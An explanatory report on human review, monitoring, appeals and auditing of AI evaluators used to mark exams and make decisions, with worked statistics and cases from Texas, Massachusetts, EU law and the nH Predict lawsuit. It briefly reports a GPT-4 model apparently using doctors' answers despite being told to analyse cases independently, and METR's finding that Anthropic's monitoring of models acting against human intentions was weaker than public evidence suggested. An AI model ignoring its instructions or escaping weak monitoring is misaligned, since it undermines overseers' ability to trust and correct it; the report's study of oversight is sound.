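For the example exam, assume that reviewers who see the evaluator's verdict overturn 40% of the wrong verdicts they read, and that examiners who mark without seeing it catch 85%. Neither percentage comes from research. Assume also, for now, that nobody overturns a correct verdict.

| Design | Scripts read | Wrongful fails left | Wrongful passes left | Errors corrected per 100 scripts |
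|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 1,200 | 200 | – |
| Approve or overturn each fail | 3,000 | 720 | 200 | 16 |
| Approve or overturn every verdict | 10,000 | 720 | 120 | 6 |
| Blind marking of all fails | 3,000 | 180 | 200 | 34 |
| Blind marking of all scripts | 10,000 | 180 | 30 | 12 |
| Blind marking of a random quarter | 2,500 | 945 | 158 | 12 |

Reviewing all of the evaluator's fails is efficient because so many are wrong. With blind marking, examiners read about three scripts for each error they correct. But this review finds none of the 200 wrongful passes. Blind marking all 7,000 passes would find 170 of them, with examiners reading about 41 scripts for each one. Whether the extra reading is justified depends on how much harm an unqualified practitioner could do to a client or patient.

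Random review corrects only about 255 wrongful fails and 43 wrongful passes, so even at this size it is mostly useful for measuring the evaluator's errors.

Reviewing low-confidence cases can do better than either, if the confidence scores are good. By the earlier rough calculation, the 2,000 least confident scripts would contain about 900 errors with the best of the three models tested and about 530 with the worst. Blind markers would correct about 765 of these errors with the best model and 450 with the worst, or 38 and 23 per 100 scripts reviewed. This method can also catch wrongful passes, which a review of fails cannot. For critical tasks, Clegg and colleagues propose sending a case to a person when several LLM judges disagree, taking into account how severe an error would be. Low confidence won't flag errors that the evaluator makes confidently, and disagreement won't flag errors that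 all the judges share.

A board could instead review scripts near the pass mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks on 20 handwritten university exams, each worth 20 marks. The marks correlated at 0.97, but the AI's were 0.68 higher on average, and individual scores could differ by about two marks. The study concludes that the AI can assist an instructor but shouldn't replace one near grade boundaries. Reviewing scripts near the boundary is sensible for small errors, but it wouldn't help a candidate whose script the AI had badly misread, because that score could be far from the boundary.

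Examiners who mark blind will also make mistakes. If they pass 10% of the 1,800 candidates whom the evaluator rightly failed, and their verdict stands, they create 180 new wrongful passes. Added to the 380 errors left after blind marking of all fails, that makes 560 errors, still fewer than the 920 left when reviewers approve or overturn each fail. To avoid the new errors, the board can have a senior examiner settle all 1,200 disagreements. Reviewers who see the evaluator's verdict would probably overturn fewer correct verdicts, and this advantage is larger when the evaluator is very accurate.

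### Keeping both judgements independent

Examiners who receive only scripts that the evaluator failed can infer the verdict even if the score is hidden, so their marking isn't blind. Mixing in 1,000 randomly chosen passes would make the verdict less obvious and let examiners correct about 24 wrongful passes, but it would increase the reading by a third.

The evaluator shouldn't see the examiner's answer either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American doctors on written cases. One group consulted the model from the start, while the other answered first, then gave it the case and their answers for a second opinion. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but saw signs in the transcripts that it used the doctors' answers anyway. An LLM judge used as a second marker should therefore receive only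 the script.

The trial also complicates the case for having people answer first. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group that used it, so relying on it usually helped. Everett and colleagues were trying to improve doctors' answers, whereas a board that uses reviewers to catch an evaluator's mistakes needs to know what the reviewers would have decided without the evaluator.

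One compromise is to have examiners record a verdict before they see the evaluator's, then let them revise it. In the trial's second-opinion group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the AI's assessment. A board that keeps both the original and revised verdicts can see which revisions helped.

### Time, authority and training

If marking a script properly takes 12 minutes, blind marking of 3,000 fails takes 600 hours, or 30 hours each for 20 examiners. Marking all 10,000 scripts takes 2,000 hours. A board that allows two minutes per fail needs only 100 hours, but an examiner can hardly read a long script in that time. If this quick look did overturn 40% of wrongful fails, it would correct more errors per hour than blind marking, but leave four times as many wrongful fails in place. The board should measure the percentage of wrongful fails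 that examiners overturn at the pace it intends to use.

Time pressure may affect reviews in ways that a count of mistakes doesn't show. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth. It is safer for an exam board to work out how many scripts its examiners can read properly, and choose the most useful ones, than to split the available hours across every script.

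Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the evaluator, and nothing should discourage them from using it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Green lists these requirements among the measures that researchers should test. They may deter careless overrides, but they also give a busy examiner a reason to agree if agreeing takes only one click. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that difference in effort. A board also shouldn't set a target for how often examiners agree with the evaluator, or count overrides against them.

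Training offers limited protection against AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors did significantly worse on six invented cases than those offered advice without errors. Specific warnings may be more useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could err said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. However, it is easier to notice that a system makes errors than to identify each one.

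The board can test its reviewers by planting errors. It might take 100 scripts whose correct verdict an expert panel has settled, attach the opposite verdict, and mix them into the ordinary work. If reviewers overturn 40, the true rate at which they catch such errors is probably between 30% and 50%. Half the reviewers could mark the same scripts without seeing a verdict, to show how much the displayed verdict influences the others. The planted verdicts must never reach candidates, and reviewers should know that the board runs such tests, though not which scripts it uses.

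### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act spells out the provider's duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
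- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For an exam board, this means examiners would need to know, for example, that the evaluator is harsher on candidates who trained abroad, and be able to change a result. The article doesn't require overseers to judge every case or to catch a minimum share of errors, so a board could give its examiners all these abilities and still leave most wrongful fails in place. Awareness of automation bias is a modest protection, given how the trained physicians fared.

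The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may still know what the system concluded. An exam board has no such duty, but it could adopt separate verification for its most serious decisions and hide the evaluator's verdict from both reviewers.

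### Keeping examiners able to mark

All of these designs depend on people who can mark well, and using an evaluator may gradually reduce how many there are. Williamson lists a loss of assessment expertise among the possible consequences of AI marking, and Green cites work from 1983 on how automating part of a job can erode the skills needed for the rest. If 50 examiners share the example exam's 10,000 scripts, each marks 200, but each marks only 60 if they review just the scripts the evaluator fails.

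Reviewing only the scripts the evaluator fails also changes what examiners see. About 20% of all candidates should fail, compared with 60% of those the evaluator fails. Examiners who read only these scripts see few good ones, and their sense of the standard may drift. Reviewing only low-confidence scripts has a similar drawback, because new examiners usually learn on straightforward scripts before they attempt contested ones.

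An exam board can help preserve its examiners' independent judgement by giving each of them a regular quota of randomly chosen scripts to mark blind, and by training new examiners on full sets of scripts. The blind marking also provides the control sample, the random set of live cases used to measure how often the evaluator is currently wrong. It also keeps enough people competent to mark by hand if the board has to withdraw the evaluator mid-session. If examiners instead learn the standard mainly from the evaluator's marks, they will agree with it more even if its marking has not improved, and the board will lose the independent judgement it needs to find the evaluator's errors.

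## Monitoring and appeals once decisions are being made

The board can also use the quota of blind marking that keeps examiners in practice to check whether the evaluator still works as well as it did in validation. It needs to do this while marking is under way, because a vendor can update a model, a coaching firm can discover a trick and a regulator can change a rule at any time. The board can't rely on appeals to find the errors, because many people who wrongly fail never appeal and hardly anyone appeals against a pass.

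### Fixing the version

Before marking starts, the board should freeze everything that affects a mark: the model version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the code that turns the model's output into a score. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract should require the vendor to keep that version available until the last appeal is over. Otherwise two candidates who write the same answer in different weeks may get different marks, and nobody will be able to rerun the version that produced a disputed mark.

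A well-meant edit to a prompt can make results worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five prompt conditions on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each task. In one task, the models had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them properly. Adding general rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of cases Qwen 2.5 got right from 26 to 9. Stricter instructions about the output helped both models on a different task, extracting data in a fixed format. Neither task was marking and both models are old, but a board can't tell from reading a new prompt whether it will lead to better marking than the last one.

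Commey recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever the system changes, and suggests at least 100 of them for a system in its early stages. An exam board needs more, since 100 scripts would measure a 14% error rate only to within about seven percentage points. It should also compare the old and new versions script by script. Suppose an expert panel has settled the verdicts on the board's 400 test scripts, and the old version gets 56 wrong and the new one 52. If only 30 scripts were misjudged by both versions, the new one has corrected 26 errors and introduced 22. Someone should read those 22 scripts. If most of them use the same unusual method, the new version is worse for candidates who were taught that method, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

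### Watching the evaluator at work

Once marking begins, the board can mix scripts with known verdicts into each week's work, track the distribution of the evaluator's scores, and have examiners mark a random control sample blind. Different problems show up in different checks, which helps the board find the cause.

| Cause | Scripts with known verdicts | Distribution of scores | Control sample |
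|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Evaluator's marks change | Usually shifts | Errors usually rise |
| Candidates are weaker | No change | More fails | Little change |
| A new rule makes an old answer wrong | No change | May not change | Errors rise |
| Examiners become stricter | Examiners' marks change | No change | Errors appear to change |

To detect the last of these problems, the board also has to give examiners some of the known scripts, without telling them which ones they are.

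The distribution of scores takes no extra work to collect and covers every candidate, but a change in it can have more than one cause. Suppose the example exam's 10,000 scripts arrive at 1,000 a week. If the evaluator's fail rate jumped from 30% to 38%, the board would almost certainly notice within a week. But, as calculated earlier, either a fall in specificity or a weaker group of candidates can produce that jump, so the board needs the control sample to know which has happened.

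Texas has run a routine like this on a large scale. According to the Texas Education Agency, the state's contractors produced four reports a day during the spring 2024 tests. These covered how many answers had gone to human scorers and why, how well the engine agreed with human scorers on the random sample, and how it performed on unusual answers and on those it had marked as low-confidence. People scored about 28% of answers, and their scores were final.

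Texas updates its scoring engine during the session. A few days after testing closed, the contractor retrained the engine on that spring's answers and rescored every answer with the new version. This is fair to students because the same version scores all of them, but it depends on human scores arriving quickly. The contractor used only 29% of the random sample's short answers and 17% of its essays to retrain the engine and check the result.

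The retraining also shows why a board should decide beforehand which sample it will use to judge the engine. On one tenth-grade question, the engine's agreement with human readers was lower than the agreement between two readers. The gap was 7.1 percentage points in a sample of 1,919 answers that the contractor had held back from retraining, which exceeded the state's limit of 5.25. In the full random sample of 45,037 answers, the gap was 4.6 points, so the question passed. The larger sample gives a more precise figure, but roughly a quarter of its answers had been used to retrain the engine, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

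### A control chart for the example exam

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a limit that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. Suppose examiners mark a random 200 of each week's 1,000 scripts blind, which takes about 40 hours, and count how often the evaluator was wrong. Its normal error rate is 14%, so the standard error of the weekly figure is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 2.45 percentage points.

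By convention, the limit is three standard errors above normal, or 14 + (3 × 2.45) = 21.4%. The board therefore raises an alarm when it finds 43 or more errors. If nothing has changed, this will happen in about one week in 400.

If specificity falls to 75%, the error rate becomes (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.25) = 22%. An average week then has 44 errors, barely over the limit, so each week has about a 60% chance of an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 84% after two weeks and 94% after three. In each of those weeks, the evaluator wrongly fails about 80 more qualified candidates than usual. The board can correct these fails before anyone receives a letter if it releases all results at the end of the session, but not if it releases them every week.

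The chart is slow to detect smaller changes. If specificity falls only to 80%, the error rate is 18% and each week has about a 12% chance of an alarm, so the average wait is more than eight weeks. A cumulative sum chart detects such changes sooner. Each week, the board subtracts 32 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it turns negative. The 32 is halfway between the 28 errors expected normally and the 36 expected at an 18% error rate. The total normally stays near zero, but at an 18% error rate it grows by about four a week. If the board sets the alarm at 15, the average wait is about four weeks by a rough calculation, and false alarms remain rare.

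Charting wrongful fails and wrongful passes separately also helps. In the earlier example of candidates who pad their essays, sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. The overall error rate again rises to 18%, which the basic chart has a 12% chance of catching each week. But about 40 of the 200 scripts come from candidates who should fail, and the evaluator normally passes four of these but passes about 12 after the padding begins. A chart of wrongful passes alone, with its limit set in the same way, would raise an alarm at ten, so it would have about an 80% chance of catching the padding each week.

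### When to stop

The board should decide how it will respond to an alarm before marking starts, because it is much harder to agree to stop a week before results are due. It might stop releasing results at once and have examiners mark another 400 scripts blind, which would usually be enough to tell a 22% error rate from a 14% one. If they confirm the problem, the board withdraws the evaluator and re-marks the scripts that the fault could have affected. It should include scripts from before the week of the alarm, since the chart often takes two or three weeks to react. *Making the Grade* (Seamon, 2026) describes a similar rule in Texas, where the state pauses the engine, reprograms it and rescores all the affected answers.

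Some errors should trigger an investigation even when the chart shows a normal error rate. If the evaluator gives an excellent script zero, for example, the board needs to know why. A rise in how often examiners overrule the evaluator is also a useful trigger. MedJUDGE, a framework for medical LLM judges, sets a threshold for overrides.

A stopping rule is only credible if the board has a fallback. If it withdraws the evaluator halfway through, examiners have 5,000 scripts left to mark. At 12 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, or 20 hours for each of 50 examiners, which is feasible if the board has booked them in advance. The operator of a much larger system may not have enough people. The Texas agency says that marking all essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers as it uses now, so it could hardly switch within a week. Such an operator can return to an earlier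 version if an update caused the fault, have people handle the most consequential cases first, or postpone the results.

### Missing evidence about people who were rejected

A lender can't check its refusals the way an exam board can re-mark a failed candidate's script, because it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an evaluator seem to be working well when it is getting worse.

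Suppose a lender's model has the same error rates as the example exam's evaluator, and 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants would default. It rejects 3,000 people, including 1,200 who would have repaid, and lends to 7,000, of whom 200 default. If the model's specificity then falls to 75%, it rejects 2,000 people who would have repaid. The same 200 borrowers default, now out of 6,200, so the default rate the lender sees rises only from 2.9% to 3.2%. Banks routinely backtest their models by comparing predictions with what later happened, but here backtesting would miss the 800 additional wrongful refusals.

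The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random and see how many repay. If the lender did this with 200 of them, about 80 would repay under the original model and 105 under the worse one, a large enough difference to notice. Around 100 of the loans would go unpaid, so a lender would probably limit its losses by restricting the experiment to small loans or to people just below the threshold. With the second restriction, the lender would learn nothing about people whom the model wrongly scored far below the threshold.

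Other institutions can't experiment in this way. A board can't license randomly chosen candidates who failed, and a hospital can't withhold treatment to find out whether an alarm was false. But an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below its cut-off, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. This would at least show whether the filter rejects people the employer's own recruiters would want.

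### Appeals in Texas

Schools in Texas can ask the state to have a person rescore a student's written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, compared with 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had first graded 58% of those scores, and people had graded the rest.

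The agency defends automated scoring mainly on cost and speed. Its spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the state's estimate works out to a saving of about $5 or $6 per student. Fewer than 0.5% of written reading answers had their scores changed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the scoring was wrong, because nobody reread most of the answers.

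Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the surge in requests to superintendents learning about the process from each other and from the news. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Requests tripled while the number of raised scores only doubled, so the success rate seems to have fallen from about 31% to 21%. That fits Matney's explanation, since districts new to the process may have sent in weaker cases, but it doesn't rule out White's.

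Districts also have strong reasons to choose carefully which tests to submit for rescoring. Test scores affect the state's A–F school ratings, and a district pays $50 for each request that doesn't raise the score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in spring 2026, the total would be about $2.6 million. One district left students one point below the next level to the state's free automatic rescoring and requested rescoring for those two points below. Arlington also chose the papers closest to a higher level, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a school board meeting. Six of its schools later received a higher letter grade and 38 others a higher score, as CBS News reports in *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

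Arlington's appeal was nearly lost. The contractor's system listed the district's files as processed, but the contractor later said they had never reached the rescoring queue. Appeals systems therefore need their own checks, such as comparing the number of requests received with the number of decisions issued.

### Why the Texas figures do not compare people with machines

Computers do more of the marking than people do, so the 58% and 42% do not show that computers make mistakes more often. In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of answers. If the share was similar in 2026, human scores were raised at nearly twice the rate of machine scores.

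That doesn't show that people are worse markers either. Texas sends human markers the answers that the engine flags as doubtful or unusual. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the doubtful ones are often on the border between two scores. Any marker would have more scores changed on such answers. Districts then choose which tests to appeal, and nobody has published how many of the 64,489 were first graded by a computer. For a fair comparison, the state would need to take a random set of answers, have both the engine and an ordinary reader score each one, and then have experts score them without seeing either result.

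Some scores would rise on rescoring even if the first marks were as good as the second. In the random sample from 2024, two readers gave different scores for the ideas in an essay between 31% and 40% of the time, depending on the grade. If the second score was higher in half of those cases, a new reader would raise the score for ideas on 16% to 20% of randomly chosen essays. A statewide success rate of 21% is therefore weak evidence that the first scores were faulty. Dallas had a success rate of 35% on 5,420 tests in 2025 and 34% on more than 5,100 in 2026. Those rates are harder to explain by chance alone, but each test has several written answers, any of which could gain a point. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), an appeals court was not persuaded that such results show faulty scoring.

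### The success rate of appeals is not the error rate

The example exam shows how selection affects the success rate of appeals. The evaluator fails 3,000 candidates, 1,200 of them (40%) wrongly. Suppose half of the wrongly failed candidates appeal, because they are confident in their answers, and a tenth of the rightly failed do. The board then receives 600 + 180 = 780 appeals. If examiners judge them all correctly, 600 succeed, a success rate of 77%.

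In general, if *e* is the share of fails that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly failed candidates who appeal and *b* the share of rightly failed candidates who appeal, then

success rate = *e* × *a* / [*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*].

The same evaluator can produce very different results.

| Wrongly failed who appeal | Rightly failed who appeal | Appeals | Successful | Success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
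| 50% | 10% | 780 | 600 | 77% |
| 20% | 20% | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 660 | 120 | 18% |

The success rate equals the error rate only in the middle row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. The success rate also depends on the people who hear the appeals. If they see the original verdict and overturn only 40% of wrong fails, as in the earlier comparison of review designs, the success rate in the top row falls from 77% to 31%. A board that introduced a poor appeals process could present this drop as evidence that its evaluator had improved.

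Even accurate appeals leave many errors in place. In the top row, 600 qualified candidates still have a fail, and appeals don't correct the 200 wrongful passes. Appeals can also make unfairness between groups worse. As described earlier, half of the 1,200 wrongful fails went to the 2,000 qualified candidates who trained abroad. Suppose only 20% of these 600 appeal, perhaps because they don't know the system, while 80% of the other 600 do. There are still 600 successful appeals, but 24% of qualified candidates who trained abroad are left with a wrongful fail, compared with 2% of the rest, which widens the gap from threefold before appeals to twelvefold after them.

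### When one complaint reveals a wider fault

A successful appeal is most useful when it leads the board to other people with the same problem. In July 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, thought three of her school's state test essays had the wrong scores. Two seemed off by a point or two. The third had a zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent rescored it as a six. The district told the state, whose contractor found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The contractor rescored the affected essays, including those nobody had complained about, and the state had resolved the problem by early August.

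Routine checks had apparently not revealed the fault. For grades 3 to 8, people score 10% of essays after the computer has scored them, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A random tenth of the essays would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored ones, but these would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, too little to show up on a control chart. A rule that someone must investigate every very large gap between the two scores, such as zero against six, would have been much more likely to reveal the fault. The state's other safeguard, which did work, is to send preliminary results to districts and give them time to report problems before families receive the full reports.

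Massachusetts did not rescore all 750,000 essays. This is reasonable if the contractor knows exactly which essays a fault could have affected, for instance from system logs that record when the fault began and ended. The state also had the score distributions of some randomly selected batches rechecked, but a small sample can't rule out a rare fault. To be 95% confident that no more than another 1,400 essays were misscored, someone would have to reread about 1,600 randomly chosen essays and find no such error.

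A scoring error on the SAT, the American college entrance test, shows what can go wrong when the limits of a recheck are unclear, though it did not involve AI. In 2006, the College Board admitted that it had given 4,000 students the wrong scores. Its contractor then disclosed that 27,000 of the 495,000 tests had not been rechecked. Those tests contained another 375 scores that were too low, as Honawar (2006) reports in *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes*.

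Rechecking everyone is practical when the answers are short. Every year, experts in Texas review answers that consist of only a typed number, word or phrase. *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the 2026 review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of about 27,200 students, or 1.7%. The automated engine had graded none of these answers. The review helped about twice as many students as the appeals did, and nobody had to request it or risk a fee.

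According to Menchaca, that review lowers no one's score. This is kind to students but would be harder to defend for a licence. If a licensing board finds that a fault let unqualified people pass, it has to weigh their reliance on the result against the danger to their future patients or clients, so it is better to find such faults before sending out results.

### Rights to an explanation and to human review

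Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An institution can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to put their own case and to contest the decision.

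The word "solely" leaves a gap, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells an evaluator to an exam board, if the board's staff nearly always follow the evaluator's verdicts.

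In February 2025, the Court ruled on what such a person is entitled to know. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court said the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. Telling people how the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different may help. If the company says the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

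This could be a problem for LLM judges, because the Court wants an explanation of how the system actually reached its result, and a language model's stated reasons may not describe that. A board that relies on an LLM judge may find it easier to have an examiner mark the script again and explain the new mark. EU candidates contesting a mark can also normally ask to see their exam answers and the examiners' comments, which the Court held to be personal data in a 2017 case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland.

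Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision wasn't solely automated. People significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. They probably can't use this right before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed. Article 86 also doesn't give them a right to a new decision.

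American credit law focuses on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must generally tell applicants of a refusal within 30 days, and either state the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, even if the lender used a model that is hard to explain. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. The credit agency must usually investigate the dispute within 30 days.

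An American applicant can therefore get a wrong debt removed from the record, but neither law gives a general right to have a person reconsider the application. If the data are correct but the model weighs them badly, the applicant has nothing in the report to dispute. This is like letting exam candidates check that the board scanned all their pages, but not letting them challenge the mark. A licensing board can offer more by sending each failed candidate the script and the marks for each criterion. On request, it can also have an examiner who hasn't seen the evaluator's verdict mark the script again. If it charges a fee to discourage hopeless appeals, it should refund the fee when the result changes and waive it for people who can't afford it.

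## Independent audit and the interests of those who run the evaluator

Blind marking, monitoring and refunding appeal fees all cost a board money, but other people bear most of the cost of the evaluator's errors. In the example exam, suppose examiners' time costs £8 a script and each wrongly failed candidate loses £5,000 in earnings before the next sitting. Blind marking all 3,000 fails would cost the board £24,000. If examiners catch 85% of the wrongful fails, as assumed earlier, 1,020 candidates avoid losing a combined £5.1 million, but the board receives none of that. If it charges £300 for a resit, it would collect £360,000 from the 1,200 people it wrongly failed.

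This matters even if nobody at the board wants wrong results, because a manager only has to keep postponing a check that would probably cost the board money. Lawsuits and bad publicity encourage checking, but only if somebody outside the board finds the errors.

Vendors have a related problem, because buyers often compare evaluators by how closely they agree with human markers. At an exam where 5% of candidates should fail, a program that passes everyone would agree with the examiners 95% of the time, while the example exam's evaluator would agree only 85% of the time. A vendor can also leave out hard cases. The 2,000 scripts on which a good model is least confident contain about 900 of the 1,400 errors, by the earlier rough calculation. Dropping those scripts would raise reported agreement from 86% to about 94% without improving the marking.

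### The dispute over nH Predict

The conflict is stronger in health insurance, because an insurer that refuses to pay for care keeps the money. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a tool called nH Predict to predict what care patients will need after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older Americans) sued the company over the tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies used the tool to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. They also allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and that the company disciplined employees who departed from its predictions.

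UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool only helps inform families and care providers about a patient's likely needs, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The complaint says that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals, and at least 18 would succeed. As with exam appeals, the success rate isn't the error rate for all denials, but it gives the insurer no reason to assume that the other 9,980 were right. If many of those were wrong, the insurer would save far more on them than it lost on appeals.

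No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order came after more than two years of litigation, for documents that an auditor would request in the first week. The court then reset the timetable for evidence and for class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 17 August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence (*Plaintiffs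 Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### What an auditor does

An auditor should decide on the question, and what would count as a bad answer, before seeing any results. For the licensing board, asking whether the evaluator wrongly fails more than 10% of qualified candidates, either overall or among those who trained abroad, is better than asking whether it is fair, which is too vague. In the example exam, the evaluator wrongly fails 15% of qualified candidates overall and 30% of those who trained abroad.

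The auditor needs a record of every script the evaluator marked, including any that the board later withdrew or re-marked, and should draw the sample itself. If the board picks the scripts, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor also needs access to the version of the evaluator that produced the marks. By submitting scripts and seeing the scores, it can test whether padding raises a mark, but it can't find out why. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers consider wider access, for example through a service that lets auditors run any test without seeing the vendor's confidential model weights.

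Examiners who don't work for the board then mark the sample blind. With 400 fails and 400 passes chosen at random, they would expect to find about 160 wrongful fails and 11 wrongful passes. They could report that 40% of the evaluator's fails are wrong, give or take five percentage points. The auditor also adds extra scripts from small groups and the kinds of unusual and deliberately misleading answers described earlier.

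An auditor checks the human review by comparing the written procedure with what reviewers do. If the procedure calls for a full reading but the system's logs show examiners confirming fails after 20 seconds, those examiners aren't following it. The auditor can plant errors to measure how many wrong verdicts the reviewers catch. The auditor should also interview reviewers without their managers present and ask what happens to people who often overrule the evaluator. An auditor of nH Predict would have to ask UnitedHealth's staff the same question.

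Finally, the auditor publishes the question the audit set out to answer, the version tested, the results with their margins of error, who paid, and any data or access that the board refused. The board should then say what it will change and by when, because otherwise it can carry on as before even if the audit finds serious faults.

### Who carries out the audit

An institution can audit itself, pay an outside firm, or face an audit by a regulator.

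| | Internal | Commissioned | Regulator-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the fullest | Whatever the contract allows | Can be compulsory |
| Independence | Weak, because auditors and developers share an employer | Limited, because the client chooses and pays the auditor | Strongest, though regulators can face political pressure |
| Cost | Staff time | Auditor's fees | Public money, plus staff time to respond |

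Internal audit is cheap enough to do often, and it works better if the auditors report to someone who doesn't gain from the evaluator, an arrangement banks use for their models. A commissioned audit brings in outsiders, but they may want to be hired again, just as rating agencies want repeat business from the bond issuers who pay them. The client can also hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If a flawed evaluator has a 20% chance of passing any one audit, and the auditors' judgements are independent, a vendor that hires five auditors has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. Requiring clients to register each audit before it starts, and to publish the result whatever it is, would make this much harder. A regulator can avoid the problem by choosing the auditor and charging the institution.

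Readers may be unable to check an outside auditor's verdict even when the auditor is candid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples missing from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review and did neither. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

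METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. A licensing board's auditor should insist on the same right, since some candidates' data and security checks will have to stay private.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers from using a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

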